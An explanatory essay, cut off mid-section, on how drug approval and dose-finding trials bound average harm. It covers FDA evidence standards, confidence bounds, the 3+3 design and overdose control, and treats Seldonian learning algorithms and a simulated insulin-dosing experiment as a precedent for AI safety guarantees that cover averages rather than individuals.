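# Average Safety and Individual Risk in Drug Approval, as a Precedent for AI Safety Guarantees

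## What a drug approval claims, and about whom

Drug approval is a government regulator's decision to let a company sell a medicine for a stated use. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its reviewers rely mainly on clinical trials, in which hundreds or thousands of people take the drug. These trials show how often patients in a group got better and how often they suffered a particular harm, but a patient starting the drug wants to know what it will do to them. Doctors have long dealt with this gap between group results and individual outcomes. It now matters in computer science too, because the designers of some learning algorithms, called Seldonian algorithms, offer a similar guarantee that an average harm stays below a limit, with a stated confidence.

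### What a randomised trial measures

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison, usually a placebo or an existing treatment. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in characteristics nobody thought to measure. If the outcomes differ by more than luck would plausibly produce, the investigators can attribute the difference to the drug rather than to the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect or observers' hopes. If 20% of the comparison group and 15% of the treated group die, the drug's estimated effect is to reduce the death rate by 5 percentage points.

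Statisticians call this figure the average treatment effect, and it is literally an average. Each patient goes into one group and has one outcome, so nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient in the other group. Rekkas, Paulus and colleagues (2020) mostly avoid the phrase "individual treatment effect" for this reason in *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, a review of methods for tailoring trial results to patients. They also note that the more varied the patients in a trial are, the more widely doctors can apply its result, but the harder it is to say which of those patients the average describes.

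In severe malaria, the average benefit of a drug was a poor description of many patients but a sound basis for recommending it. The largest trial ever run in the disease compared two injected drugs, artesunate and quinine, in African children, and the World Health Organization then recommended artesunate worldwide. Watson and Holmes (2020), in *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes*, reanalysed the trial, ranking the children by their risk of dying on admission. They found that artesunate's advantage came from a very large effect in the sickest. Part of this difference would appear even if the drug reduced every child's risk by the same proportion. If a drug removes 30% of everybody's risk, a child with a 40% chance of dying gains 12 percentage points and a child with a 2% chance gains 0.6 (both starting risks are invented). The findings are not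 a reason to withhold artesunate from the children at lower risk. Outside Southeast Asia, where the parasite has become resistant to this family of drugs, Watson and Holmes see no prior reason to think that any patient with severe malaria fails to benefit.

Investigators calculate the rate of a harm by dividing the number of people who suffer it by the number who took the drug, over a stated period. The rate is an average risk for a particular population at a particular dose, so it may change if the mix of patients changes, even though the drug is the same.

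In the study of decisions, a policy is a rule that maps what a person or device observes to what they do. "Give artesunate to every child admitted with severe malaria" is a policy, and so is a formula that turns a blood sugar reading into a dose of insulin. Medical statisticians speak of a treatment regime, which the review by Rekkas and colleagues defines as a rule that takes a patient's measured features and returns "treat" or "do not treat". The review defines the best regime as the one with the highest expected outcome across the whole target population, so even a rule that treats each patient differently is judged by its average outcome.

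### "Safe" and "effective" in law

*Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance for companies, starts from the premise that all drugs have adverse effects. The FDA therefore judges a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use in its labelling. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. On this reading, regulators can approve a leukaemia drug with a rate of severe reactions that would keep a hay fever tablet off the market. For either kind of drug, they do not claim that nobody will be harmed, and they make no claim about patients or doses outside the label.

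The test for effectiveness is more definite. A law Congress passed in 1962 requires a company to supply "substantial evidence", meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations on which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. According to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), the FDA for decades took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two, so that the second could show that the first result was not a fluke.

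The protection that a second trial gives is easy to calculate. By convention, investigators test for benefit at a one-sided significance level of 0.025: they set the bar so that a drug with no effect would clear it by luck in 1 trial out of 40. If the luck in one trial has nothing to do with the luck in the other, an inert drug clears both with probability

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

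This figure is the chance that an inert drug passes, which differs from the chance that a drug which has passed is inert. To calculate the second chance from the first, we also need to know what share of the drugs entering trials are inert. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10 works and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If 1,000 candidates each go through one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 inert ones pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass do nothing. After a second trial, 81 working drugs and less than one inert drug remain on average. If half of all candidates worked, less than 3% of the drugs that passed a single trial would be inert. The FDA likewise says that the chance of a wrong conclusion depends on the prior probability that the drug works and the power of the trial (its chance of detecting a real effect), as well as on the significance level.

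The multiplication also assumes exactly two trials. A company that ran five on an inert drug would have roughly a 1 in 170 chance of at least two successes. This is one reason it matters that the FDA considers all the relevant trials and not a chosen pair. The multiplication also accounts only for luck. Two trials of identical design can share a flaw, such as side effects that let patients guess which treatment they received, and the second trial then repeats the first one's error. For this reason, the FDA regards success in two trials of different design as potentially more persuasive.

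### One pivotal trial as the default

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary (2026), the head of the FDA's biologics centre and its commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence to approve a novel product, instead of two trials. Confirmatory evidence can be laboratory work on how the drug acts, results in a related disease, animal models, data on similar drugs or records from ordinary care. They accept that requiring a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6, but argue that this suits a world in which companies test substances with almost no idea whether they should work, and that modern developers mostly know more than that. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or a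 stand-in for the one that matters, or the first trial has some defect.

Approval on a single trial predates this change. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and the agency has used that authority heavily. The Independent reports that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the past five years were cleared on a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, told reporters that the change would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs were already being approved on one trial. That seems right, and common diseases will also have the most future patients.

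The legal position is less settled than the announcement suggested. Former senior officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The draft guidance that followed in June is not binding, and it will replace the FDA's 1998 guidance only once the agency finalises it. Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) gives 22 September 2026 as the deadline for comments. Makary had left by October, and BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

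AMR.Solutions' *FDA Jun 2026 draft rev. 1 vs. Dec 2019 draft* (2026), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the FDA listed two trials first in 2019 and lists one trial plus confirmatory evidence first in 2026. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets this as making the single trial the default, though the draft does not use that word. To rely on a single trial, a company needs either strong confirmatory evidence, which generally means controlled trials in a related disease or of a related drug, or a "highly persuasive" trial, with a broad population, an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, few missing data, and results that hold up across subgroups. The FDA warns that the usual significance threshold of 0.025 may be too lax if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work.

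A single trial could in principle protect against a chance result as well as two trials do, if the FDA demanded a significance level of 0.000625, but it could not protect as well against flaws peculiar to one design. Deva Puranam, an industry adviser quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, worries that outlier results will pass for breakthroughs. Prasad and Makary answer that bad controls and dubious outcomes can make even two, three or four trials misleading. Both points are right as far as they go, and the disagreement is about how good the single trial will be.

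All of this concerns whether the drug works. The two-trial arithmetic does not give an upper limit on the harm the drug could cause. The FDA notes that trials large enough to prove an effect may be too small or too short to judge safety, so some harms become apparent only after approval.

### Thirty reactions in 3,000 patients

Take an invented drug. In its trials 3,000 patients receive it and 30 have a severe reaction, of a kind that never occurs without the drug. The observed rate is 30/3,000, or 1.0%. Another 3,000 patients would probably have produced a slightly different count, so the company's statisticians report a bound as well. They look for the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few reactions, and fix "reasonably" at 5%. In symbols, the upper bound *u* solves

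P(30 or fewer reactions in 3,000 patients, if the true rate is *u*) = 0.05.

The Poisson distribution, the standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives a *u* of about 1.36%. At that rate, the expected number of reactions is about 41, and only 1 trial in 20 would have 30 or fewer. *u* is called a one-sided 95% confidence bound. A confidence interval also has a lower limit.

The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most about 5% of trials, whatever that rate is. If the true rate is 1.5%, for example, the bound falls below it only when the trial produces 33 reactions or fewer, which happens about 4% of the time. After running one trial, the statisticians cannot tell whether their bound is above the true rate.

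The finished statement is that, with 95% confidence, the rate of severe reactions is at most 1.36%. The confidence level, often written 1 − δ, is how often the procedure gives a true bound over repeated samples of data, and δ, here 5%, is how often it may fail. The 1.36% is a limit on a rate across a population. Neither number is the chance that a given patient will react, which is an individual risk and depends on what is known about that patient. The statement therefore does not justify telling a patient "we are 95% sure that this is safe for you".

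A correct upper bound can still allow many injuries. If a million people take the drug and the true rate equals the bound, about 13,600 of them will have a severe reaction. The bound would also be correct if 10,000 did. The bound also depends on how many patients are tested. If the company had run one trial of 1,500 patients instead of two, and seen 15 reactions, the observed rate would still be 1.0%, but the upper bound would be 1.54%. Fewer trials can therefore mean a looser limit on harm, even when one trial is enough to show that the drug works.

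### One rate, two populations

Even if the true rate of severe reactions is exactly 1%, patients may not share the risk equally. Suppose everyone in one population has a 1% chance of a severe reaction, while in another, 1 person in 20 carries a trait that gives them a 20% chance and the other 19 have no risk. The average risk is the same, since 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If a million people from either population took the drug, about 10,000 would react. But in the second population, all the reactions would occur among the 50,000 people with the trait, so a test for it would let doctors prevent every reaction by withholding the drug from 5% of patients.

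People often confuse three quantities: uncertainty about the rate, the rate itself, and its variation between people. The gap between the estimate of 1.0% and the upper bound of 1.36% reflects uncertainty about the rate, which more data reduces. With 300 reactions in 30,000 patients, the upper bound would fall to 1.10%. More data doesn't change the rate itself, which falls only if somebody changes the drug, the dose or the choice of patients. A company can therefore collect enough data to be almost certain of the rate even when the rate is unacceptably high.

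Variation between people is the one that investigators cannot detect from a count of reactions. If they draw patients at random and give each the drug once, a patient whose trait is unknown has a 1% chance of reacting in either population. Any given total is therefore equally likely in both. Even with a million patients, investigators could not tell the populations apart from the total alone. They would need to measure the trait or something correlated with it. Otherwise, they could give the drug again to people who had reacted once, if that were ever ethical. In the first population 1% of them would react again, and in the second 20% would.

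Suppose the drug's benefit is worth a 1% risk of a severe reaction but not a 20% risk. The benefits then outweigh the risks for every patient in the first population, but for only 19 in 20 patients in the second, where the remaining patient would be better off without the drug. Because the benefits outweigh the risks on average in both populations, a regulator who saw only the totals would approve the drug in both cases and would be applying the legal standard correctly. Rekkas and colleagues describe work in which researchers sorted patients in real trials by their predicted risk and could identify groups who gained nothing, or did worse, from a treatment that helped on average. In simulations, the same method could find such groups even when the usual comparisons of one characteristic at a time suggested that the effect was the same for everyone.

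## Limits on harm in dosing: early trials and learned insulin policies

A regulator weighs average benefit against average harm once the trials are over. Researchers have to choose doses long before that, when few people have taken the drug and nobody knows its rate of harm. In cancer trials, they have rules for this choice that limit the rate of harm at a dose and the chance that they have misjudged that rate. Computer scientists have proposed a similar rule for software that adjusts insulin doses. The cancer rules limit average harm across patients, while the insulin rule limits average harm across the days of a single patient.

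### Three patients at a time

Phase I trials are usually the first tests of a drug in people. In cancer trials, most participants have advanced disease and many have run out of other treatments. Investigators start with a low dose and raise it in steps because they expect higher doses to do both more good and more harm. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the aim as preserving safety without giving too many patients doses too weak to help them.

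Investigators measure harm by counting dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to stop the trial from raising the dose. They are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients would have such a toxicity. That share is conventionally around 30%, according to *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*. Investigators choose a lower share if the toxicity could kill and a higher one if patients recover from it.

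Many investigators find this dose with the 3+3 design, the most common of the simple rule-based methods according to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022. They give three patients the same dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, the investigators treat three more at the same dose, and go higher only if none of the new patients has a toxicity. Once two patients at a dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity, they stop and usually recommend the next lower dose.

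Suppose that one patient in three would have a toxicity at the current dose, so that it is already slightly above a 30% target. The investigators can go higher in two ways:

- No toxicities in the first three patients: (2/3)³ ≈ 0.296.
- One toxicity in the first three patients and none in the next three: 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.132.

Together these come to about 43%, which is how often the investigators would move on from a dose that is already too toxic to one that is worse. They would also make the opposite mistake, stopping 29% of the time at a dose where only one patient in five has a toxicity.

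Three or six patients are too few to separate these cases. The 3+3 design lets investigators raise the dose after no toxicities in three patients or one in six, although the 95% upper bounds on the toxicity rate are then 63% and 58%. These bounds come from the same kind of calculation that gave 1.36% for 30 reactions in 3,000 patients. The design also has no stated confidence level, so investigators cannot make it stricter for a more dangerous drug.

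Statisticians have objected to the 3+3 design for decades. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports an overwhelming consensus among them that better methods exist. In the simulations reviewed in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, the 3+3 gave more patients doses that were too high or too low than did designs that fit a statistical model to the results. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (October 2025) says that simple rules such as the 3+3 are still the mainstream method because they are easy to use.

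### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed escalation with overdose control, a method that uses the results from every patient so far to choose the next dose. An overdose is any dose above the maximum tolerated dose. Before the trial, the statistician chooses a curve that relates the dose to the chance of a toxicity, and a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each version of the curve. After each result, they update these plausibilities and recalculate the probability that each dose is an overdose. The next patient gets the dose at which this probability equals a preset limit, which Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, call the feasibility bound.

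Many trials have a fixed list of doses, and their investigators use a later form of the rule, which *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* sets out. With typical numbers, they may give dose *d* only if

Pr(π_d > 0.33, given the results so far) < 0.25,

where π_d is the share of patients who would have a dose-limiting toxicity at dose *d*. If toxicity always rises with the dose and the target is 33%, this form agrees with the original, because a dose is above the maximum tolerated dose exactly when its toxicity rate is above the target.

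*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives the example of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, whose investigators gave each new patient the largest dose that met this condition. The 33% is a choice, and investigators used 35% in *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel*. Investigators still use the 25% limit, for example in *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a 2026 report on an antibody drug for breast, ovarian and endometrial cancer.

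The rule sets two limits. The 33% limit applies to an average risk, the toxicity rate among all the patients who might take the dose. The 25% limit applies to the chance that this rate is above 33%. Investigators can therefore go ahead when they are only a little more than 75% sure that the toxicity rate is at most 33%. A much stricter rule would keep many patients on doses too weak to help.

A simplified version with a single dose shows how the rule responds to data. Suppose every toxicity rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the trial (a flat prior). If six patients take the dose and none has a toxicity, the probability that the true rate exceeds 33% is 0.67⁷, or about 0.06. The table gives the other results and compares them with the 3+3 design.

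| Toxicities in six patients | Probability that the true rate exceeds 33% | Overdose control | 3+3 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | Dose allowed | Go higher (already after three patients) |
| 1 | 0.27 | Dose not allowed | Go higher |
| 2 | 0.58 | Dose not allowed | Stop |

After one toxicity in six patients, investigators using overdose control cannot give another patient even the same dose, while those using the 3+3 design move to a higher one. Overdose control allows the dose again after two toxicities in 12 patients. The observed rate is the same, but with more data the probability that the dose is too toxic falls to 0.14.

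With so few patients, the prior strongly affects the result. A flat prior puts the probability that the toxicity rate exceeds 33% at 0.67 before anyone has taken the drug, so it would rule out treating even the first patient. In a real trial, statisticians need a prior that allows the starting dose, based for instance on animal tests. They also use results from other doses, because an absence of toxicities at a high dose is evidence that a lower dose is safe.

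Investigators can start with a strict limit and relax it as results come in, so that they are most cautious when they know least. But Wheeler and colleagues point out that if the limit is relaxed on a fixed schedule, some versions of the method can recommend a higher dose just after a patient has had a toxicity. This can happen when relaxing the limit raises the recommended dose by more than the toxicity lowers it. They propose letting the limit depend on the toxicities seen so far.

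Because the investigators check every patient's dose, the expected share of patients who get an overdose is also at most the feasibility bound, according to *GUIP1*, a description of software for such trials. The simulations in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* used 30 patients and a bound of 25%, so at most 7.5 patients per trial should get an overdose on average. This holds only if the curve and the prior are sound. The limit also applies only to overdoses, meaning doses that are too high. Many patients who get one will have no toxicity, while some patients on an acceptable dose will.

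### A toxicity budget for the whole trial

Two designs from machine learning set their limit on the whole trial instead of on each dose. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, call theirs SEEDA. It aims to help as many of the trial's patients as possible, subject to

Pr(share of the *n* patients who have a toxicity ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

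where θ is the target toxicity rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

A trial can keep its average toxicity rate within a limit while many patients get an overdose. Suppose the limit θ is 33%, and 20 patients get a dose with a toxicity rate of 20% while 10 get a dose with a rate of 50%. The expected number of toxicities is 4 + 5 = 9 in 30 patients, or 30%, which is within the limit even though a third of the patients got a dose with a rate well above it.

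SEEDA begins by testing each dose, including the highest, on one patient per dose. It then keeps a list of admissible doses and chooses the one that seems most promising as a treatment. Shen and colleagues describe the admissible doses as meeting the toxicity limit with high confidence, but their formula is more permissive. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the estimated toxicity, so a dose stays on the list until the data show fairly clearly that it is too toxic. Consistent with this reading, their proofs show that SEEDA rarely excludes a safe dose and reliably excludes unsafe ones only after enough patients have been treated. Overdose control instead requires evidence in a dose's favour before any patient receives it.

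The guarantee Shen and colleagues prove is also slightly weaker than their original goal. It covers the average of the true toxicity rates of the doses given, and allows this average to exceed θ by a small amount. They also show that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a fixed bound, however large the trial. This would be a negligible share of a trial with thousands of patients, but phase I trials are small, and the bound grows when a dose's toxicity rate is close to the limit and therefore hard to classify.

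*SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for trials of two-drug combinations that also limits the average toxicity rate over the trial's patients. For each patient, the algorithm picks the combination most likely to be close to the target rate. It then uses cautious estimates of each dose's toxicity rate to check whether the average over the patients so far, including this one, would stay within the target plus a small margin.

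The check can become very loose. Suppose the allowance is 0.35 per patient, and the first ten patients each took a combination with a cautiously estimated toxicity risk of 0.25. With the eleventh patient, the total allowance is 3.85, and the trial has used 2.5 of it. The remaining 1.35 is more than 1, so the check would pass any combination, even one certain to cause a toxicity. The algorithm would not seek out such a combination, because it aims for the target rate. But the eleventh patient's safety would depend on the estimate being right, because the safety limit would add no protection.

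If the preferred combination would exceed the budget, the algorithm chooses one whose cautious estimate is within the target. If every combination looks too toxic, it can stop the trial without recommending any. Lee and colleagues prove that, given the model and the results, the average stays within its limit with probability at least 1 − δ as long as the budget has never been exceeded. They also offer a version with separate limits for groups of patients who may tolerate the drugs differently. Each limit still applies to an average, but over patients who are more alike.

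### The Seldonian guarantee

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to choose an insulin dose before every meal. Too small a dose leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over years, while too large a dose can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The right dose differs from person to person, so choosing it is a natural task for software that learns from a patient's own records.

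Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), used this task to illustrate a general framework for learning algorithms. They called algorithms that fit the framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *D* is all the data the algorithm learns from, such as 100 days of a patient's meals, doses and blood sugar readings.
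- *a* is the learning algorithm, and *a*(*D*) is what it returns after learning from *D*. Here that is a policy for choosing insulin doses.
- *g* is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user defines. It gives every policy a number, and a policy is acceptable if its number is zero or less.
- δ is the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy.

In the insulin example, *g* is the expected harm per day under the new policy minus that under the present one. Suppose the user counts a day with low blood sugar as 1 and any other day as 0. If the present policy leads to low blood sugar on 10% of days and a new one on 8%, then *g* = 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, and the new policy is acceptable. At 12%, *g* would be 0.02 and the policy would be unacceptable. These percentages are expected values, meaning averages over all the days a policy could produce. Nobody can observe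 them directly, so the algorithm has to estimate them from *D*.

If the present policy is bad, a new policy that is only compared with it can be nearly as bad and still pass. The user can instead set a fixed limit on harm. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that would be acceptable only if it called a malignant tumour benign at most 0.1% of the time.

Only the data are random in the formula, so the 1 − δ describes the procedure, like the 95% in the drug company's bound on severe reactions. With δ at 0.05, the algorithm would return an unacceptable policy for at most about 5% of the datasets that researchers might have collected. Once it has returned a policy, that policy either increases the average harm or doesn't, and the probability no longer applies.

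Thomas and colleagues considered a rule like overdose control's, which would let an algorithm return any policy that it judged likely enough to be safe. Overdose control's 25% is a Bayesian probability, a degree of belief about a dose given a prior and the data, whereas δ is a frequentist one, a rate of failure over repeated sets of data. Thomas and colleagues rejected the Bayesian rule because a learning algorithm may compare many policies. If 27 unsafe policies each have an independent 5% chance of looking safe by luck, at least one will look safe 75% of the time, and the algorithm may choose it. The danger is smaller in a cancer trial, which has only a few doses on a single rising toxicity curve, so bad results at one dose count against every higher dose.

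The researchers don't promise that harm will never occur. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, says that such a promise is impossible in general. *AI Safety*, the team's UMass introduction for a wider audience, adds that an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

### Choosing a policy, then testing it

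A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data into two parts. It uses the first part for candidate selection, picking one policy predicted to perform well and pass the safety test. It then runs the safety test on the second part, calculating an upper bound on *g* with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm needs the split because a policy chosen for its good record on some data has usually benefited from luck in those data, so testing it on them again would make it look better than it is. Trialists run a new trial for the same reason when they notice a promising result in a subgroup of an old one.

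"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable by definition. In the insulin example, the patient then stays on the present policy. That is reasonable when the present policy is tolerable, but some tasks have no tolerable policy to fall back on. An algorithm that always gave this answer would always meet the guarantee but would be useless. To judge a Seldonian algorithm, we also need to know how often it finds a new policy and how much data it needs to find one.

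The amount of data needed depends heavily on the statistical test. Suppose we know that the present policy leads to low blood sugar on 10% of days, and a patient has tried a candidate policy that did so on 5% of days (both figures are invented). To be 95% confident that the candidate's true rate is no more than 10%, an algorithm using Hoeffding's inequality, which makes almost no assumptions about the data, would need about 600 days. With Student's t-test, it would need a little over 50 days, but that test assumes that averages of the data follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only two or three bad days in 50.

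Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee depends on approximations of this kind, as their insulin algorithm's does. They defend using such approximations by noting that high-risk medical research also relies on t-tests. This defence is fair when the measure of harm varies smoothly from day to day, as theirs did, but weaker for a rare, all-or-nothing event, for which trial statisticians can use exact methods.

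### The 2019 insulin experiment

The policy in the experiment was a bolus calculator, a formula that recommends a dose of insulin before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

A doctor adjusts the correction factor (CF) and the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio (CR) for each patient. For someone with a blood sugar of 180 mg/dL and a target of 108 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the formula gives 11.8 units of insulin if the CR is 10 and the CF is 12.5. It gives 14.3 units if the CR is 8.5 and the CF is 10. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the first pair of settings was close to the best possible, and the second led to frequent low blood sugar.

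Thomas and colleagues simulated all the patients with a model of human metabolism that the FDA has accepted as a substitute for animal tests of diabetes treatments. Each record, which they call a history, covered one day with three meals of random size at random times. The calculator drew a new CR and CF every day from a starting range like one a doctor might propose.

The settings had to vary so that the algorithm could compare them. But the starting range included settings that often caused low blood sugar, so a real patient would have had low blood sugar on some days while supplying the data. The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns afterwards, whereas overdose control protects people while the investigators are still learning.

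The algorithm tested 27 candidates rather than selecting just one. Each was a range of settings a quarter the size of the starting range. The daily settings were spread evenly over the starting range, so with 100 days of data, about 25 days fell within any given candidate's range. The algorithm estimated the candidate's harm from those days and used a rough model of a similar patient to reduce the noise.

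Testing 27 candidates on the same data makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. To compensate, the algorithm divided its 5% allowance for error by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the present policy. Each test therefore had an error rate of about 0.2%, and the chance of an error in any of them was at most about 5%. The algorithm then returned the passing candidate that it predicted would control blood sugar best overall.

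Thomas and colleagues measured harm by how far blood sugar fell below 108 mg/dL at each minute of the day. They squared each shortfall, so that a minute at 54 counted about 29 times as much as a minute at 98, and averaged the results over the day. The measure therefore allows trade-offs even within a single day. A policy that added half an hour at 54, which is dangerously low, would count as no worse if it also raised blood sugar from 98 to 108 for 15 hours.

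For one simulated adult, they repeated the experiment 200 times at each amount of data, from 5 days to a year. With δ at 0.05, the guarantee allowed the algorithm to return a more harmful policy in 5% of trials, but it never did. It began to find new policies with about one month of data, and with about six months it always found one.

The comparison algorithm used the same data and the same 27 candidates but had no safety test. It always returned the candidate with the best predicted score, and the score penalised both high and low blood sugar. With little data, it often returned policies that made low blood sugar worse. Thomas and colleagues plotted its failure rate and put it at about 5% or less from roughly 75 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm began to find new policies frequently at about the same point, which they see as evidence that the guarantee requires little extra data. The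 result also suggests that the safety test mattered mainly in the first 75 days, when the Seldonian algorithm protected the patient mostly by keeping the current policy.

No failures in 200 trials is good evidence of a low failure rate for that one simulated adult, with a 95% upper bound of 1.5% at any given amount of data. The researchers also ran 32 trials on each of ten simulated adults and reported failure rates well below 5%. Thirty-two trials are too few to confirm this for any one adult, since even zero failures would leave an upper bound of 8.9%.

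Low blood sugar became less common, but the patient spent more time with high blood sugar. This did not count as a failure because the constraint did not cover high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues had expected the increase, because within that starting range, settings that reduced one problem made the other worse. When they reran the experiment with a limit on time spent above 180 mg/dL, none of the 27 candidates could meet the limit and improve the overall score, so the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. With a different and worse starting range, it reduced both low and high blood sugar.

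The researchers presented this work as a proof of principle and did not intend either algorithm for use on patients. Their calculator did not account for insulin still active from earlier doses, and their simulation left out exercise, which can have a large effect on blood sugar. Other Seldonian algorithms have been built since.

### Whose average it is

In a phase I trial, the toxicity rate is an average over patients. As with the severe reactions to the invented drug, investigators cannot tell from the number of toxic reactions alone whether all patients face the same risk. Someone with diabetes, by contrast, takes insulin thousands of times, so an algorithm can estimate that person's own rate of harm, and their records will show any unusual sensitivity to insulin. Thomas and colleagues emphasise this advantage and call the result a "personalized guarantee", which patients could easily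 take to mean more than it does.

The guarantee is personal only because the data came from one person, which the formula does not require. Suppose a company pooled the records of 1,000 patients and used the algorithm to choose one policy for them all. If the share of days with low blood sugar fell from 2% to 1% for 900 patients and rose from 2% to 8% for the other 100, the average would fall to 1.7%. The new policy would be acceptable according to *g*, even though one patient in ten would have four times as many days with low blood sugar.

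Even when the algorithm runs separately for each patient, the confidence level describes a group. If 10,000 patients each used it once with δ at 0.05, up to about 500 could end up with a policy that gave them more low blood sugar than before, and no patient could tell from the guarantee whether they were among them. The inner average covers one patient's days, but the failures allowed by δ still fall on particular patients.

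The average is also valid only if future days resemble the days in the data. The experiment ensured this by keeping the simulated patient's metabolism fixed and drawing meals from the same random process throughout. A real patient may fall ill, lose weight or start working night shifts, and the guarantee does not cover the new circumstances until the algorithm has data from them.

Even if nothing changes, an average over days is a poor guide to the risk on a particular day. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of low blood sugar every day under the present policy. Under a new policy, the chance is 15% on the one day in ten when they exercise and zero on the other days. The average falls to 1.5%, so the new policy passes, but their risk on exercise days is more than seven times what it was. They could ask for a separate limit on exercise days, but the algorithm would need to know which days those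 were, and collecting the same number of them would take ten times as long.

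## What one patient's risk means

A patient who hears that a drug causes a severe reaction in 1% of people will probably want to know their own chance. That can mean how often the reaction occurs in people like them, or a tendency specific to their body. For harms that also happen without the drug, such as death, it can mean the chance that the drug causes a harm they would otherwise have avoided. Doctors can estimate the rate in similar people from trial data. Statisticians disagree about whether a personal tendency exists, and about whether the chance that the drug causes an otherwise avoidable harm should affect treatment.

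### People like the patient

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys the possible meanings of "individual risk". One of its examples is Sam, whose life insurer wants to know the chance that he will die within 12 months. The usual method is to choose a few characteristics, such as age, sex, smoking and exercise, find people in the mortality records who match Sam on all of them, and use their death rate as his risk. These people are Sam's reference class.

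The answer depends on which characteristics the insurer chooses. In the earlier example where 1 person in 20 carries a trait that gives them a 20% chance of a reaction, a carrier's risk is 1% if the reference class is all patients and 20% if it is all carriers. Both figures are correct, since each is the true rate in its class.

Here the narrower class is clearly more useful, but sometimes neither class contains the other. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose, using invented figures, that Karl has failed 10% of his other exams and that 40% of other students fail statistics. Either figure could serve as his risk of failing, and a good forecast would have to combine them somehow. A patient starting a new painkiller has the same problem, because their own record with similar drugs may suggest a different risk from other people's record with this drug.

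People can easily mistake a group's risk for a fact about themselves. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

Matching patients on more characteristics makes the class more like the patient but also smaller. Watson and Holmes describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A class containing only the patient would match perfectly but supply only one outcome. In the earlier example, 30 reactions in 3,000 patients gave an upper 95% bound of 1.36%. If only 300 of those patients resemble the patient being treated, and 3 of them reacted, the bound is about 2.6%. If only 30 do, and none reacted, the bound is about 10%.

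### Is there a true personal risk?

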